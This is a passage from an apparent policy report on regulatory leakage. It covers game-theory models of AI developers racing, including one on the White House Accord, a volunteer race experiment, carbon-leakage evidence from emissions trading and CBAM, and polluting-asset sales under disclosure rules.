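The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each developer count all the danger that its own research adds closes only 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others' losses would push developers past the assumed speed even without a contest, so no strength of contest can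 explain that speed. Competition therefore accounts for a large part of the pressure in this model, but its exact share depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

Gan also considers what would happen if developers published every capability finding immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. He notes that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and helps foreign rivals. These limits are a reason not to treat openness as a substitute for a common rule.

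### A rule about safety that leaves speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

Such an agreement could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. Suppose it led all three to raise the share of computing they use for safety from 5% to 25%. Because their models would be safer, they would also race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%.

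Putting the accord's terms into law would make them binding but would still leave developers free to choose their speed. A safety framework that requires tests and documents but never delays a release also leaves them that choice. It may make each model safer, but it does little to protect a developer that wants to slow down. The race model does not cover how well audits or internal controls work, so it is not evidence that they are ineffective. A framework that stopped a company from releasing a model until it met a safety standard would also affect speed, so Gan's argument would apply less to it.

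### One restrained developer among three

None of the 2026 models includes a regulator that covers some firms and exempts others. The closest case in Gan's paper is a single developer that adopts the research share the common rule would set, while its two rivals choose freely. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

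The rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% instead of speeding up to take advantage. If they had kept it at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61%. Measured in cumulative hazard, the leakage rate is therefore negative, at roughly −20% to −25%. One developer's restraint achieves little mainly because the other two remain dangerous even after cutting back.

This depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals. In Gan's model with N developers, a small act of restraint by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a developer is worth without it. Gan assumes a prize of three times that value. With two developers, the threshold is zero, so the rival slows down. With three developers, the threshold equals the assumed prize, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others, although the large one above does.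 With four, the threshold is eight, so the rivals speed up.

Under Gan's formulas, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%, because its rivals finish some four years earlier. The table below compares its position with the two simple games. The last two rows apply each paper's formulas to that paper's illustrative numbers. Each row uses a different unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

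| Setting | All careful | All fast | Fast while others are careful | Careful while others are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful/fast game | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance variant | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | 10 | 1.18 | 5.45 | 0.74 |
| Gan | 1.6 | 0.48 | 2.7 | 0.38 |

In the *Racing to Ruin* row, a firm that keeps going after its rival stops earns less than if both had stopped, so each firm mainly needs assurance that the other will stop. In Gan's row, a developer that raises its research share to 5% while the others keep to the common rule increases its payoff from 1.6 to 2.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise would not hold without enforcement. In both cases, a firm that is careful alone does worse than in an open race, as supporters of a common duty claim. But the models differ on whether a duty needs penalties or only reliable information, and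 no industry evidence yet shows which is closer to the truth.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people, with equal numbers of men and women and an average age of 28.5. About 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

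The researchers paired the volunteers and asked each one to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, they could see both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

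The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

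The next table gives the average earnings of players who always make the same choice, and how often the volunteers actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
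| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, these payoffs form an assurance game. Two players who always chose Safe would earn far more than two who always chose Unsafe, and neither would gain by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. Yet the volunteers in these groups chose Unsafe more than half the time.

One reason may be that a player could gain by cheating just a little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player's chance of a setback would be less than 7%, and they would earn about 103 points on average instead of 59. A duty that stopped only the most reckless behaviour would not remove this incentive.

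### What made players choose Unsafe

The researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear sign that it did.

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two groups. The differences were small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. The researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group. Differences between the people recruited may therefore explain part of the result.

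The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The level-playing-field argument depends on this behaviour, which suggests that restraining one competitor could make the other more careful. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the analysis they had registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

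The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent, players chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead. It is plausible that laggards take more risks, and this would matter if an exempt developer were trying to catch up with regulated ones, but the experiment offers only modest support for it.

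Fernández Domingos and Han also cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when it could improve their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the reward. They mention a repeated patent-race experiment by Zizzo (2002) too. This research supports the claim that competition can encourage risk-taking, though the effect varies with the rules of the contest.

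### From volunteers to companies

An experiment of this kind can show that people become less careful when an opponent is careless, even if they don't particularly like risk. This is useful because companies' accounts of racing pressure may be self-serving. A developer that blames its rivals for a hasty release might have released the model anyway.

The experiment cannot show how strongly companies react. The volunteers played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, against one anonymous opponent whose every move they could see. An AI developer has several rivals, hides much of its work, and has to consider its reputation, investors and possible lawsuits. Its decisions also pass through managers and boards, who may be more cautious than a single volunteer, or under more pressure to win.

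The risk in the experiment also fell only on the winner who had taken it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm careful rivals and the public too. Developers might have more reason to race than the volunteers did, because others would bear much of the harm, but they might also have more reason to cooperate, because one company's accident could ruin them all.

Above all, no group in the experiment played under a safety rule. Every pair faced the same competition, and only the size of the private risk varied. A direct test would impose a fine for choosing Unsafe on both players in some pairs and on only one in others. A one-sided duty would look more like the assurance game if exempt players became more careful because their opponents were, and more like the prisoner's dilemma if they took advantage of their opponents' care.

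## Carbon pricing: forecasts of leakage compared with measured outcomes

Much of the research on leakage from real rules concerns carbon pricing, which makes companies pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Governments usually do this through an emissions trading system, in which they limit total emissions and issue allowances for one tonne each. Companies must hand in enough allowances to cover their emissions. They can buy more or sell what they don't need, which gives each tonne a price. The EU's system, launched in 2005, covers power stations, heavy industry, and flights and shipping within Europe, which together produce about 40% of the EU's emissions.

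Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola report in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026) that 38 emissions trading systems covered about 23% of the world's emissions in 2025. Most emissions are outside any trading system, so there is plenty of room for leakage.

### How a carbon price affects emissions elsewhere

Trade is the most familiar channel and can work within months, because the foreign mills that win European customers already exist. Investment works more slowly. A steelmaker may keep its European mill running for another twenty years but build the next one outside Europe.

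Leakage through cheaper fuel depends on how coal producers respond when Europe burns less. If mines cut output sharply when the price drops, there is little spare coal for anyone else to burn. Böhringer and Rosendahl, in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, show that the fuel and trade channels reinforce each other. For example, cheaper coal lowers costs for foreign steelmakers who are already winning European orders. The spread of cleaner technology reduces leakage.

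### How economists estimate leakage

Most forecast studies use a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that represents the industries and consumers of every region. Economists choose the model's parameters so that it reproduces production and trade in a past year. They then solve it with and without the carbon price and compare emissions in each region. Nothing else changes between the two runs, so the carbon price causes the whole difference in emissions. But the result depends on assumptions, such as how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign steel. Many models also assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out leakage through investment.

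Outcome studies usually compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones to separate a policy's effects from other changes. If foreign emissions grew by 8% at regulated companies and 6% at the others, economists would attribute the extra 2 percentage points to the carbon price. To study trade, they often use a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from features such as their size and the distance between them. They then check whether imports rise as the gap between the two countries' carbon prices widens.

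Comparing companies is a poor way to detect the fuel channel. Suppose Europe's carbon price makes coal cheaper and every factory in India burns 3% more of it. A study that compares Indian factories owned by regulated European companies with other Indian factories will miss the entire increase, because it is the same in both groups.

### What the forecasts show

Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* Without any measure to prevent leakage, the estimates typically ran from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the domestic carbon price, they ran from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. With other differences between the studies held constant, the charge lowered the estimated leakage rate by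 6 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found a much wider spread, with forecasts ranging from −8.25% to 90% and averaging about 27% across the 25 studies with comparable figures. They warn that this mean is illustrative and does not describe any particular system. It is higher than Branger and Quirion's partly because of the kinds of model it includes. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than models of a single sector, such as electricity, where buyers can switch suppliers easily.

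The predicted leakage rate fell by nearly 5 percentage points for every extra 10% of world emissions that a policy covered, and by about 9 points when the policy included measures to prevent leakage. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2015 simulation by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through competition fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort. China makes so much of the world's energy-intensive output that covering it left customers with few large unregulated suppliers. The 3% excludes leakage through the fuel channel, which depends more on whether fuel-exporting countries take part.

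The level of the carbon price made almost no difference to the forecast leakage rate. This rate is the amount of emissions moved abroad divided by the amount cut at home, and a higher price increases both.

### What happened to companies in the EU's system

Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for leakage inside companies that already operated in several parts of the world. They expected these companies to move emissions more readily than others because they would not have to set up abroad first. Their data covered 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, 261 of them subject to the EU's system.

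For each company, the economists calculated Europe's share of its emissions. A company that emits 60 units in Europe and 40 elsewhere has a share of 60%, and if it moves 10 units abroad, the share drops to 50%. Leakage should have made the share fall faster at regulated companies than at unregulated ones. Across all the companies, it fell about 0.4 percentage points a year faster at the regulated ones. Among companies with European emissions at the start of each year, the difference was about 0.4 points in the other direction. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found no shift among manufacturers in the sectors that the European Commission considers most at risk.

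They ruled out a leakage rate above 14% and found that regulated companies had cut emissions outside Europe as well. The 14% limit equals Branger and Quirion's average forecast, so the study does not contradict a forecast of, say, 10%. It also covers only transfers within a company, so if a European steelmaker loses an order to an independent Indian one, the study misses the Indian company's extra emissions.

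Investment may give an earlier sign of leakage. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, compared German multinationals inside and outside the system. The average effect on investment abroad was −0.2%, though imprecisely estimated. A small group of regulated companies with relatively little money tied up in plant and machinery increased their investment outside the EU by about 52%, give or take 47 points. These companies were not heavy emitters and did not belong to the energy-intensive industries that the system mainly targets, so their moves could not have shifted much pollution.

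Koch and Basse Mama also found that regulated companies increased the number of their affiliates outside the EU by about 28% on average, give or take 24 percentage points. They suggest that the companies were making it easier to relocate later. That is plausible, but a company may open a foreign affiliate for many reasons and never move its production there.

### What other systems show

Chen and colleagues combined the outcome studies they judged to have a low risk of bias. In the table below, a positive effect means more trade, emissions or investment outside the system, and an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

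| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions transferred within firms | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the system | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These effects are not leakage rates, and the rows are not comparable with one another. Some of the investment studies count new subsidiaries while others use the value of investments, so a figure of 1.07 does not mean 107% leakage. Each row has only three or four studies, so one new study could change its result substantially.

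Investment is the only row with a clear effect. Much of the evidence comes from regional trials of emissions trading in China, where regulated firms invested more in other parts of the country and abroad within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Some also transferred emissions to unregulated sister companies. Emissions trading had the opposite effect in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, where regulated companies also cut emissions at their unregulated sites.

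The US studies cover power stations in California and a group of north-eastern states. Electricity is the same product whoever generates it, and power lines already connect these states to their neighbours, so the two-firm model would predict high leakage. One simulation put California's rate at 45%. The measured effect on generation outside the regulated states was also large, but too uncertain to establish statistically. Coal-fired generation there rose only slightly. Much of the imported power came from gas plants, which emit less than coal plants, so generation may have leaked more than pollution did.

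Two studies by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced actual leakage rates for trade. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, used satellite data to track cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Each extra dollar per tonne in the carbon price reduced plants' emissions by 1.3% on average. Leakage through trade offset about 13% of these cuts, because countries imported more rather than switching to dirtier suppliers. The underlying paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, calls this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation.

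In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3%, but a few very high rates raised the mean to 14%. The highest rates were in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. A government that regulates only those industries should therefore expect much more leakage than the median.

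Some studies of measured outcomes suggest larger leakage effects. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* describes a study in which carbon taxes reduced a country's domestic emissions but had no detectable effect on emissions from what its residents consumed, including imports. If consumption emissions did not change, net imported emissions must have risen by as much as domestic emissions fell. But consumption emissions may have changed without the study detecting it, and the researchers did not directly measure emissions in other countries.

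Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite research on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which some countries accepted limits on their emissions. The research found that the carbon embodied in those countries' imports from countries without limits rose by 8%. Together, the outcome studies support a modest average leakage rate better than they support a rate of zero.

### Why the forecasts are often higher

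The EU protected its industries from most of the cost of carbon pricing. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) describes how, until 2012, power companies and heavy industry received more free allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. Free allowances have since covered over 90% of industrial emissions. The EU gives them to sectors it considers at risk of leakage. A sector qualifies if a measure of how much it trades, multiplied by a measure of how much it emits, exceeds 0.2.

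A steelmaker that emits 100 tonnes, receives 90 free allowances and faces a price of €30 pays €300 instead of €3,000, so it has much less reason to leave. If it gets the 90 allowances however much steel it makes, it still has a reason to make less, because each tonne of emissions it avoids saves it €30 or leaves it an allowance to sell. Fixed allowances like these resemble the lump sums in the two-firm model. They can stop a company from closing or moving, but they don't stop it from losing some orders. If the number of allowances depends on output, they also protect its sales.

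Protecting industry with free allowances was expensive. Bruegel cites an estimate that 15 sectors made windfall profits of €26 billion to €46 billion between 2008 and 2019. Part of this came from charging customers for the market value of the free allowances. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, where companies had to buy most of their allowances. Low leakage from European industry is therefore less impressive, because industry had made few cuts that higher emissions elsewhere could offset.

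Prices were also low. The EU price averaged about €10 a tonne in the multinationals study, and the average cement or steel plant in the OECD data faced only about $11 even in 2021. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues developed a model to explain why higher prices might have a different effect. In their model, a company facing low prices moves a little production and does not invest in new technology. At higher prices, it invests in cleaner methods and uses them at its foreign plants too, which can make leakage negative. At very high prices, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is no longer profitable, and leakage becomes positive again. If they are right, we cannot safely extrapolate from €10 to €100. But low prices cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese firms moved investment at $5.

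Forecasts and outcome studies also measure different things. A model of the world economy can include fuel markets, which a comparison of companies mostly cannot. Outcome studies can detect new foreign subsidiaries, which many models exclude by assumption. A company study that finds no leakage and a simulation that finds 14% could both be right if most leakage occurred through fuel prices or independent competitors.

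Finally, heavy industry relocates slowly. A company that has just rebuilt a blast furnace will probably keep using it, so a study of the following eight years may find no leakage even if the company has decided never to build another in Europe. Free allowances also made waiting cheaper. The evidence from China shows that some firms react faster, but we cannot tell from the outcome studies what European industry will do when it pays the full carbon price.

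### Replacing free allowances with a border charge

The EU is now moving towards that full price. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied a charge to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is meant to gradually replace free allowances. According to Regfollower, free allowances for these goods are due to end by 2034 under a reform adopted in 2023.

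Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €75 per tonne. Without free allowances, a European mill pays €150 per tonne of steel. A foreign mill that pays no carbon price at home would have a €150 advantage in the European market, and the border charge removes it. The foreign mill can reduce the charge by making cleaner steel.

European exporters object that the charge doesn't protect them in foreign markets. If the European mill sells its steel in Brazil, it still bears the €150, but a rival from a country without a carbon price has no such cost. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026), in *Export Carbon Leakage*, compare four remedies: refunding carbon costs on exports, giving exporters extra free allowances, phasing out free allowances more slowly in exporting sectors, and paying for cleaner plants. They find that the first three would protect exporters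 sooner but tend to weaken the incentive to cut emissions. Paying for cleaner plants would preserve the incentive but cost more and take longer to work. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a temporary fund to support producers in 2026 and 2027 while it looked for a lasting solution.

India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for imposing its carbon border charge unilaterally. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), a chapter of the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, explains that many critics consider it unfair to apply a European carbon price to poorer countries that are still industrialising. The chapter adds that some of these countries could gain, because producers with cheap renewable electricity may be able to undercut more polluting competitors in Europe. In August 2026, environment ministers from the BRICS group, which includes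 India, China and Russia, rejected such charges as trade barriers, according to *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers* (Choubey, 2026).

Russia has gone further and brought a case at the World Trade Organization, which set up a panel to hear it in September 2026. EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026) reports that Russia is challenging the border charge as a barrier to trade and the free allowances as an export subsidy. Garg's *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (2026) explains the subsidy argument, which is that the EU counts a sector's exports when it decides who qualifies for free allowances. The EU maintains that both measures comply with trade law, and its representatives called the charge "non-discriminatory and even-handed" in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

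The charge could also push leakage further down the supply chain. A European carmaker that pays more for steel competes with foreign carmakers that do not, and a foreign supplier can avoid the charge by exporting finished parts instead of raw steel. ANI's *EU Tightens Carbon Border Tax Rules* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed in June 2026 to extend the charge to more than 180 processed goods and to add rules against evasion. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

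Border charges may also reduce leakage by encouraging other governments to price carbon themselves. India is seeking European recognition of its own carbon trading scheme, according to Prokerala's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026). If more countries adopted effective carbon prices, coverage would widen, and leakage is lower in the forecasts with wider coverage.

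### What carries over to plan duties

Under the two-firm model, a duty only to write a plan should cause less leakage than a per-tonne carbon charge that costs the company the same in total. But if a steelmaker must replace its furnaces to carry out its plan, the cost could be far higher than the €10 a tonne that companies paid in the multinationals study, and the low leakage measured there would be a poor guide to the leakage from the steelmaker's plan.

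Companies subject to a plan duty may also have no equivalent of free allowances. The European results show that a rule can operate for years with little detectable leakage while the government shields companies from most of its cost. Opponents of a strict plan duty worry about what happens when companies bear the whole cost, which the European results do not show.

Hemmerlé and colleagues found that carbon taxes and trading systems increased both the volume of imports and the emissions per unit imported. Policies that do not price carbon, namely non-market policies and support for technology, tended to reduce emissions per unit. A plan duty could have a similar effect if companies had to cut emissions in their supply chains, as Article 22 envisaged, and therefore asked foreign suppliers to produce more cleanly. But total imported emissions can still rise if the volume of imports grows. If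 a country's steel imports go from 100 tonnes at 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne to 120 tonnes at 1.8, its imported emissions rise from 200 tonnes to 216. The non-market category also combines different kinds of policy, so the result is only weak evidence about plan duties.

Requiring companies to have climate plans could avoid some of the border charge's problem with exports. The charge applies to goods entering the EU, so it has no effect when a European and an Indian mill compete for a customer in Brazil. Article 22 would have applied to companies, so if the Indian company had sold enough in Europe to meet the turnover test, both companies would have needed a climate plan, wherever they sold their steel.

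For frontier AI, the forecast about China is more useful than any average leakage rate, because it suggests that leaving out one large producer can matter more than leaving out many small ones. The German results are harder to apply, because the companies that increased their foreign investment had little money tied up in plant and machinery. AI developers depend on expensive data centres that are difficult to move, as well as on researchers and software that can move easily. If developers did respond to a plan duty by moving, they might open foreign offices and build research teams there well before they moved any model training.

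## Company asset sales: shifting pollution to owners under less scrutiny

When a European refinery is sold, the carbon price still applies, because the new owner must hand in an allowance for each tonne emitted. A mandatory climate plan applies to the company rather than the refinery. A company with a target for its total emissions can therefore meet part of it by selling a refinery, even though the refinery can keep emitting as much as before.

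### How a sale meets a target

Suppose a listed oil company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 2 million of them from one refinery, and plans to cut its emissions by 20%. It sells the refinery to a private company that has no plan and emitted 1 million tonnes a year before the purchase. The seller's emissions fall to 8 million tonnes, so it has met its target. Whether the two companies' combined emissions change depends on what the new owner does with the refinery.

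| Millions of tonnes a year | Seller | Buyer | Total | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| New owner runs the refinery as before | 8 | 3 | 11 | 100% |
| New owner runs it harder | 8 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 120% |
| New owner makes it cleaner | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 75% |

These rates apply only if the target caused the sale, since companies also sell refineries to repay debt or to concentrate on other businesses.

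A sale also requires a buyer. *Net-Zero Transition and Divestments of Carbon-Intensive Assets* (Gözlügöl and Ringe, 2023) argues that climate commitments create a market for polluting assets by making them worth less to some owners than to others. Suppose the refinery would earn $100 million for an owner that could run it freely, but the listed company expects only $80 million because its plan would oblige it to install expensive equipment or close the site early. Any price between $80 million and $100 million leaves both companies better off. The paper calls this "net-zero arbitrage".

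Selling also brings in cash, whereas cleaner equipment, early closure and lower output all cost money. If the company spends the cash on wind farms, the sale may eventually do some good.

Gözlügöl and Ringe apply their argument to both voluntary pledges and legal duties. They wrote while the EU and the UK were preparing to require transition plans, so their claim about duties was a prediction. They worried most about sales to private and state-owned companies. Private companies face less pressure from investors, and both disclosure rules and campaigners have mostly targeted listed companies. State-owned companies may belong to governments with little interest in cutting emissions.

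### Sales after the Paris Agreement

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Berg, Ma and Streitz (2023) compared how large emitters and listed companies that attract less attention behaved after the 2015 Paris Agreement. The large emitters' emissions fell by around 11–15% relative to the others', mostly because they disposed of polluting assets. They became 9 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of more than 75%. The increase came from sales rather than closures, and the economists found no evidence that companies did more to reduce emissions in other ways.

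In the 2024 version of the paper, Berg and colleagues estimate that such sales transferred 369 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The sellers were mainly large European companies under growing pressure from investors, and the assets shifted from Europe to the rest of the world.

The 369 million tonnes are emissions that changed owner, not an increase in the world's emissions. The 11–15% figure compares two groups, and it could overstate the first group's reduction because some buyers may have belonged to the second. If two companies each emit 100 units and one sells the other a plant that emits 5, the gap between them grows by 10, even though the seller's emissions fall by only 5. Large emitters may also have had other reasons to sell after 2015. For example, oil prices had fallen sharply,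 and some oil companies needed cash.

### What happened at American plants

*Sustainability or Greenwashing*, by Duchin, Gao and Xu, follows plants through 888 sales in the United States between 2000 and 2020 to find out whether new owners run them differently. It uses the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes data on the toxic chemicals that each plant releases. Plants must report their releases no matter who owns them, so the data continue after a sale. The inventory does not cover carbon dioxide, so the study is only indirect evidence about climate plans.

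The economists compared changes in pollution at sold plants with changes at unsold ones, including those in the same industry and state. Pollution did not fall at the sold plants, either in total or relative to production, and the new owners made no greater effort to prevent or treat it. The sellers' and buyers' other plants did not become cleaner either, so the two companies' combined pollution stayed about the same.

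Bad publicity appears to have prompted some of the sales. After a publicly reported environmental incident, a company was 1.3 percentage points more likely to sell a polluting plant, an increase that nearly doubled the usual rate. Such incidents had no similar effect on sales of non-polluting assets. Companies also tended to sell their dirtier plants.

The buyers were under less scrutiny than the sellers, though the differences were modest. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private, 5.8 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican-voting county, and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating, which scores a company's environmental, social and governance record for investors. On average, the buyers were also less likely to default than the sellers, so they were not nearly bankrupt companies that could escape clean-up costs by failing.

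Buyers also tended to be the seller's existing trading or joint-venture partners, so a seller could keep using the output of a plant it no longer owned. Xu called this a "cosmetic" redrawing of the company's boundary and said the sales were "perfectly legal" (Moist, 2025, *The Pollution Shell Game*).

Sellers' ESG ratings rose by about 22% of a standard deviation, and they talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors. Their chance of facing EPA enforcement action fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 7.4%. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because a company with fewer dirty plants gives inspectors fewer reasons to act. Sellers' share prices also responded better to the sale of a heavily polluting plant than to that of a cleaner one.

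In the 2022 draft, Duchin and colleagues excluded sales involving private equity firms and other financial companies, so their results do not show how such owners run the plants they buy.

Pollution did not rise after the sales, so these results match the 100% row of the table rather than the 120% row. The sales let companies appear cleaner without any change at the plant. The unsold plants in the comparison did not become cleaner either, which makes it less likely that the sales interrupted clean-ups already under way. But the study cannot rule out that a company under heavy pressure would have cleaned up a plant if it had been unable to sell it.

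### Reporting rules for American power plants

Some governments require companies to publish their emissions but not to cut them. These rules resemble mandatory corporate plans more than investor pressure does, because they are legally binding.

Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, which the EPA publishes. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied the program's effect on power plants. It compared covered plants with exempt ones before and after the program began, which was possible because the government already collected emissions data from smaller plants.

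Covered plants reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to exempt plants. But when a company owned both kinds, the emission rate at its exempt plants rose by 25% to 56%, depending on the method, relative to plants whose owners had no covered sites. The economists found no fall in the average emission rate across a company's plants. They concluded that companies had shifted emissions to exempt plants, and would have done so only if they expected disclosure to harm them.

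This is the clearest evidence that a duty only to report information can cause leakage to exempt sites, but the amount of pollution that moved was probably small. Suppose a covered plant generates 1 million megawatt-hours a year. At the average cut of about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour, it would emit some 59,000 tonnes less a year. An exempt plant generally has to start reporting once it emits 25,000 tonnes a year. If it doubled its emissions from 12,000 tonnes to 24,000, it would offset only about a fifth of the covered plant's cut. The companies in the study owned an average of about four covered plants and fewer than two exempt ones, so the exempt plants could offset little of the total cut.

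The company-level results are less certain than those for individual plants. About 93% of the observations came from companies with at least one covered plant, which left very few companies for comparison. Emission rates can also vary widely at plants that generate little electricity, and a quarter of the plant records in the main sample showed annual generation of about 500 megawatt-hours or less.

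Even the 7% cut may not be entirely due to the program. Covered coal and oil plants were more likely than exempt ones to change their main fuel, but natural gas was becoming cheap at the time, and large plants may have had more to gain from switching to it. Yang and colleagues ask why a coal plant just above the threshold would switch more readily than a similar one just below it. That question applies to plants near the threshold, but their main comparison includes all covered and exempt plants, many of them far from it.

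### The UK rule for listed companies

Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to publish their company-wide emissions in their annual reports. A company could lower its total by selling a site, but not by shifting emissions to an exempt site it owned, because that site's emissions would count too.

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) used verified records from the EU's emissions trading system to compare 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU. The UK companies reduced their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Both groups paid the same carbon price, so the price alone cannot explain the difference. The UK companies' emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so they did not achieve the cut simply by selling less.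 The researchers found no significant effect on profit margins.

The study excludes sites that changed owner between 2009 and 2018, so it cannot show whether the rule led companies to sell polluting sites. The exclusion also means that the 8% cut occurred at sites companies kept, which suggests that companies required to publish their emissions sometimes reduce them rather than merely selling the source. A company could still have cut its direct emissions by shutting its own generator and buying electricity from someone else. The UK rule requires companies to report emissions from bought electricity, but the study does not measure them. It also has no data on sites outside Europe.

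Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated the cut at about 16%. Downar and colleagues point out that the study relied on figures companies had disclosed voluntarily and on estimates by private data providers. A company's total emissions fall when it sells a site, so asset sales could explain some of the difference between the two results.

It is also unclear whether the cuts lasted. Witney (2026) calls them "one-off but persistent" in a review of the UK research, *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* But in the year-by-year estimates by Downar and colleagues, the gap between UK companies and the others began to close after two years. Witney considers the evidence for a causal link suggestive but not conclusive, and notes that it excludes supply-chain emissions, most companies' largest source.

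### Investor pressure and legal duty

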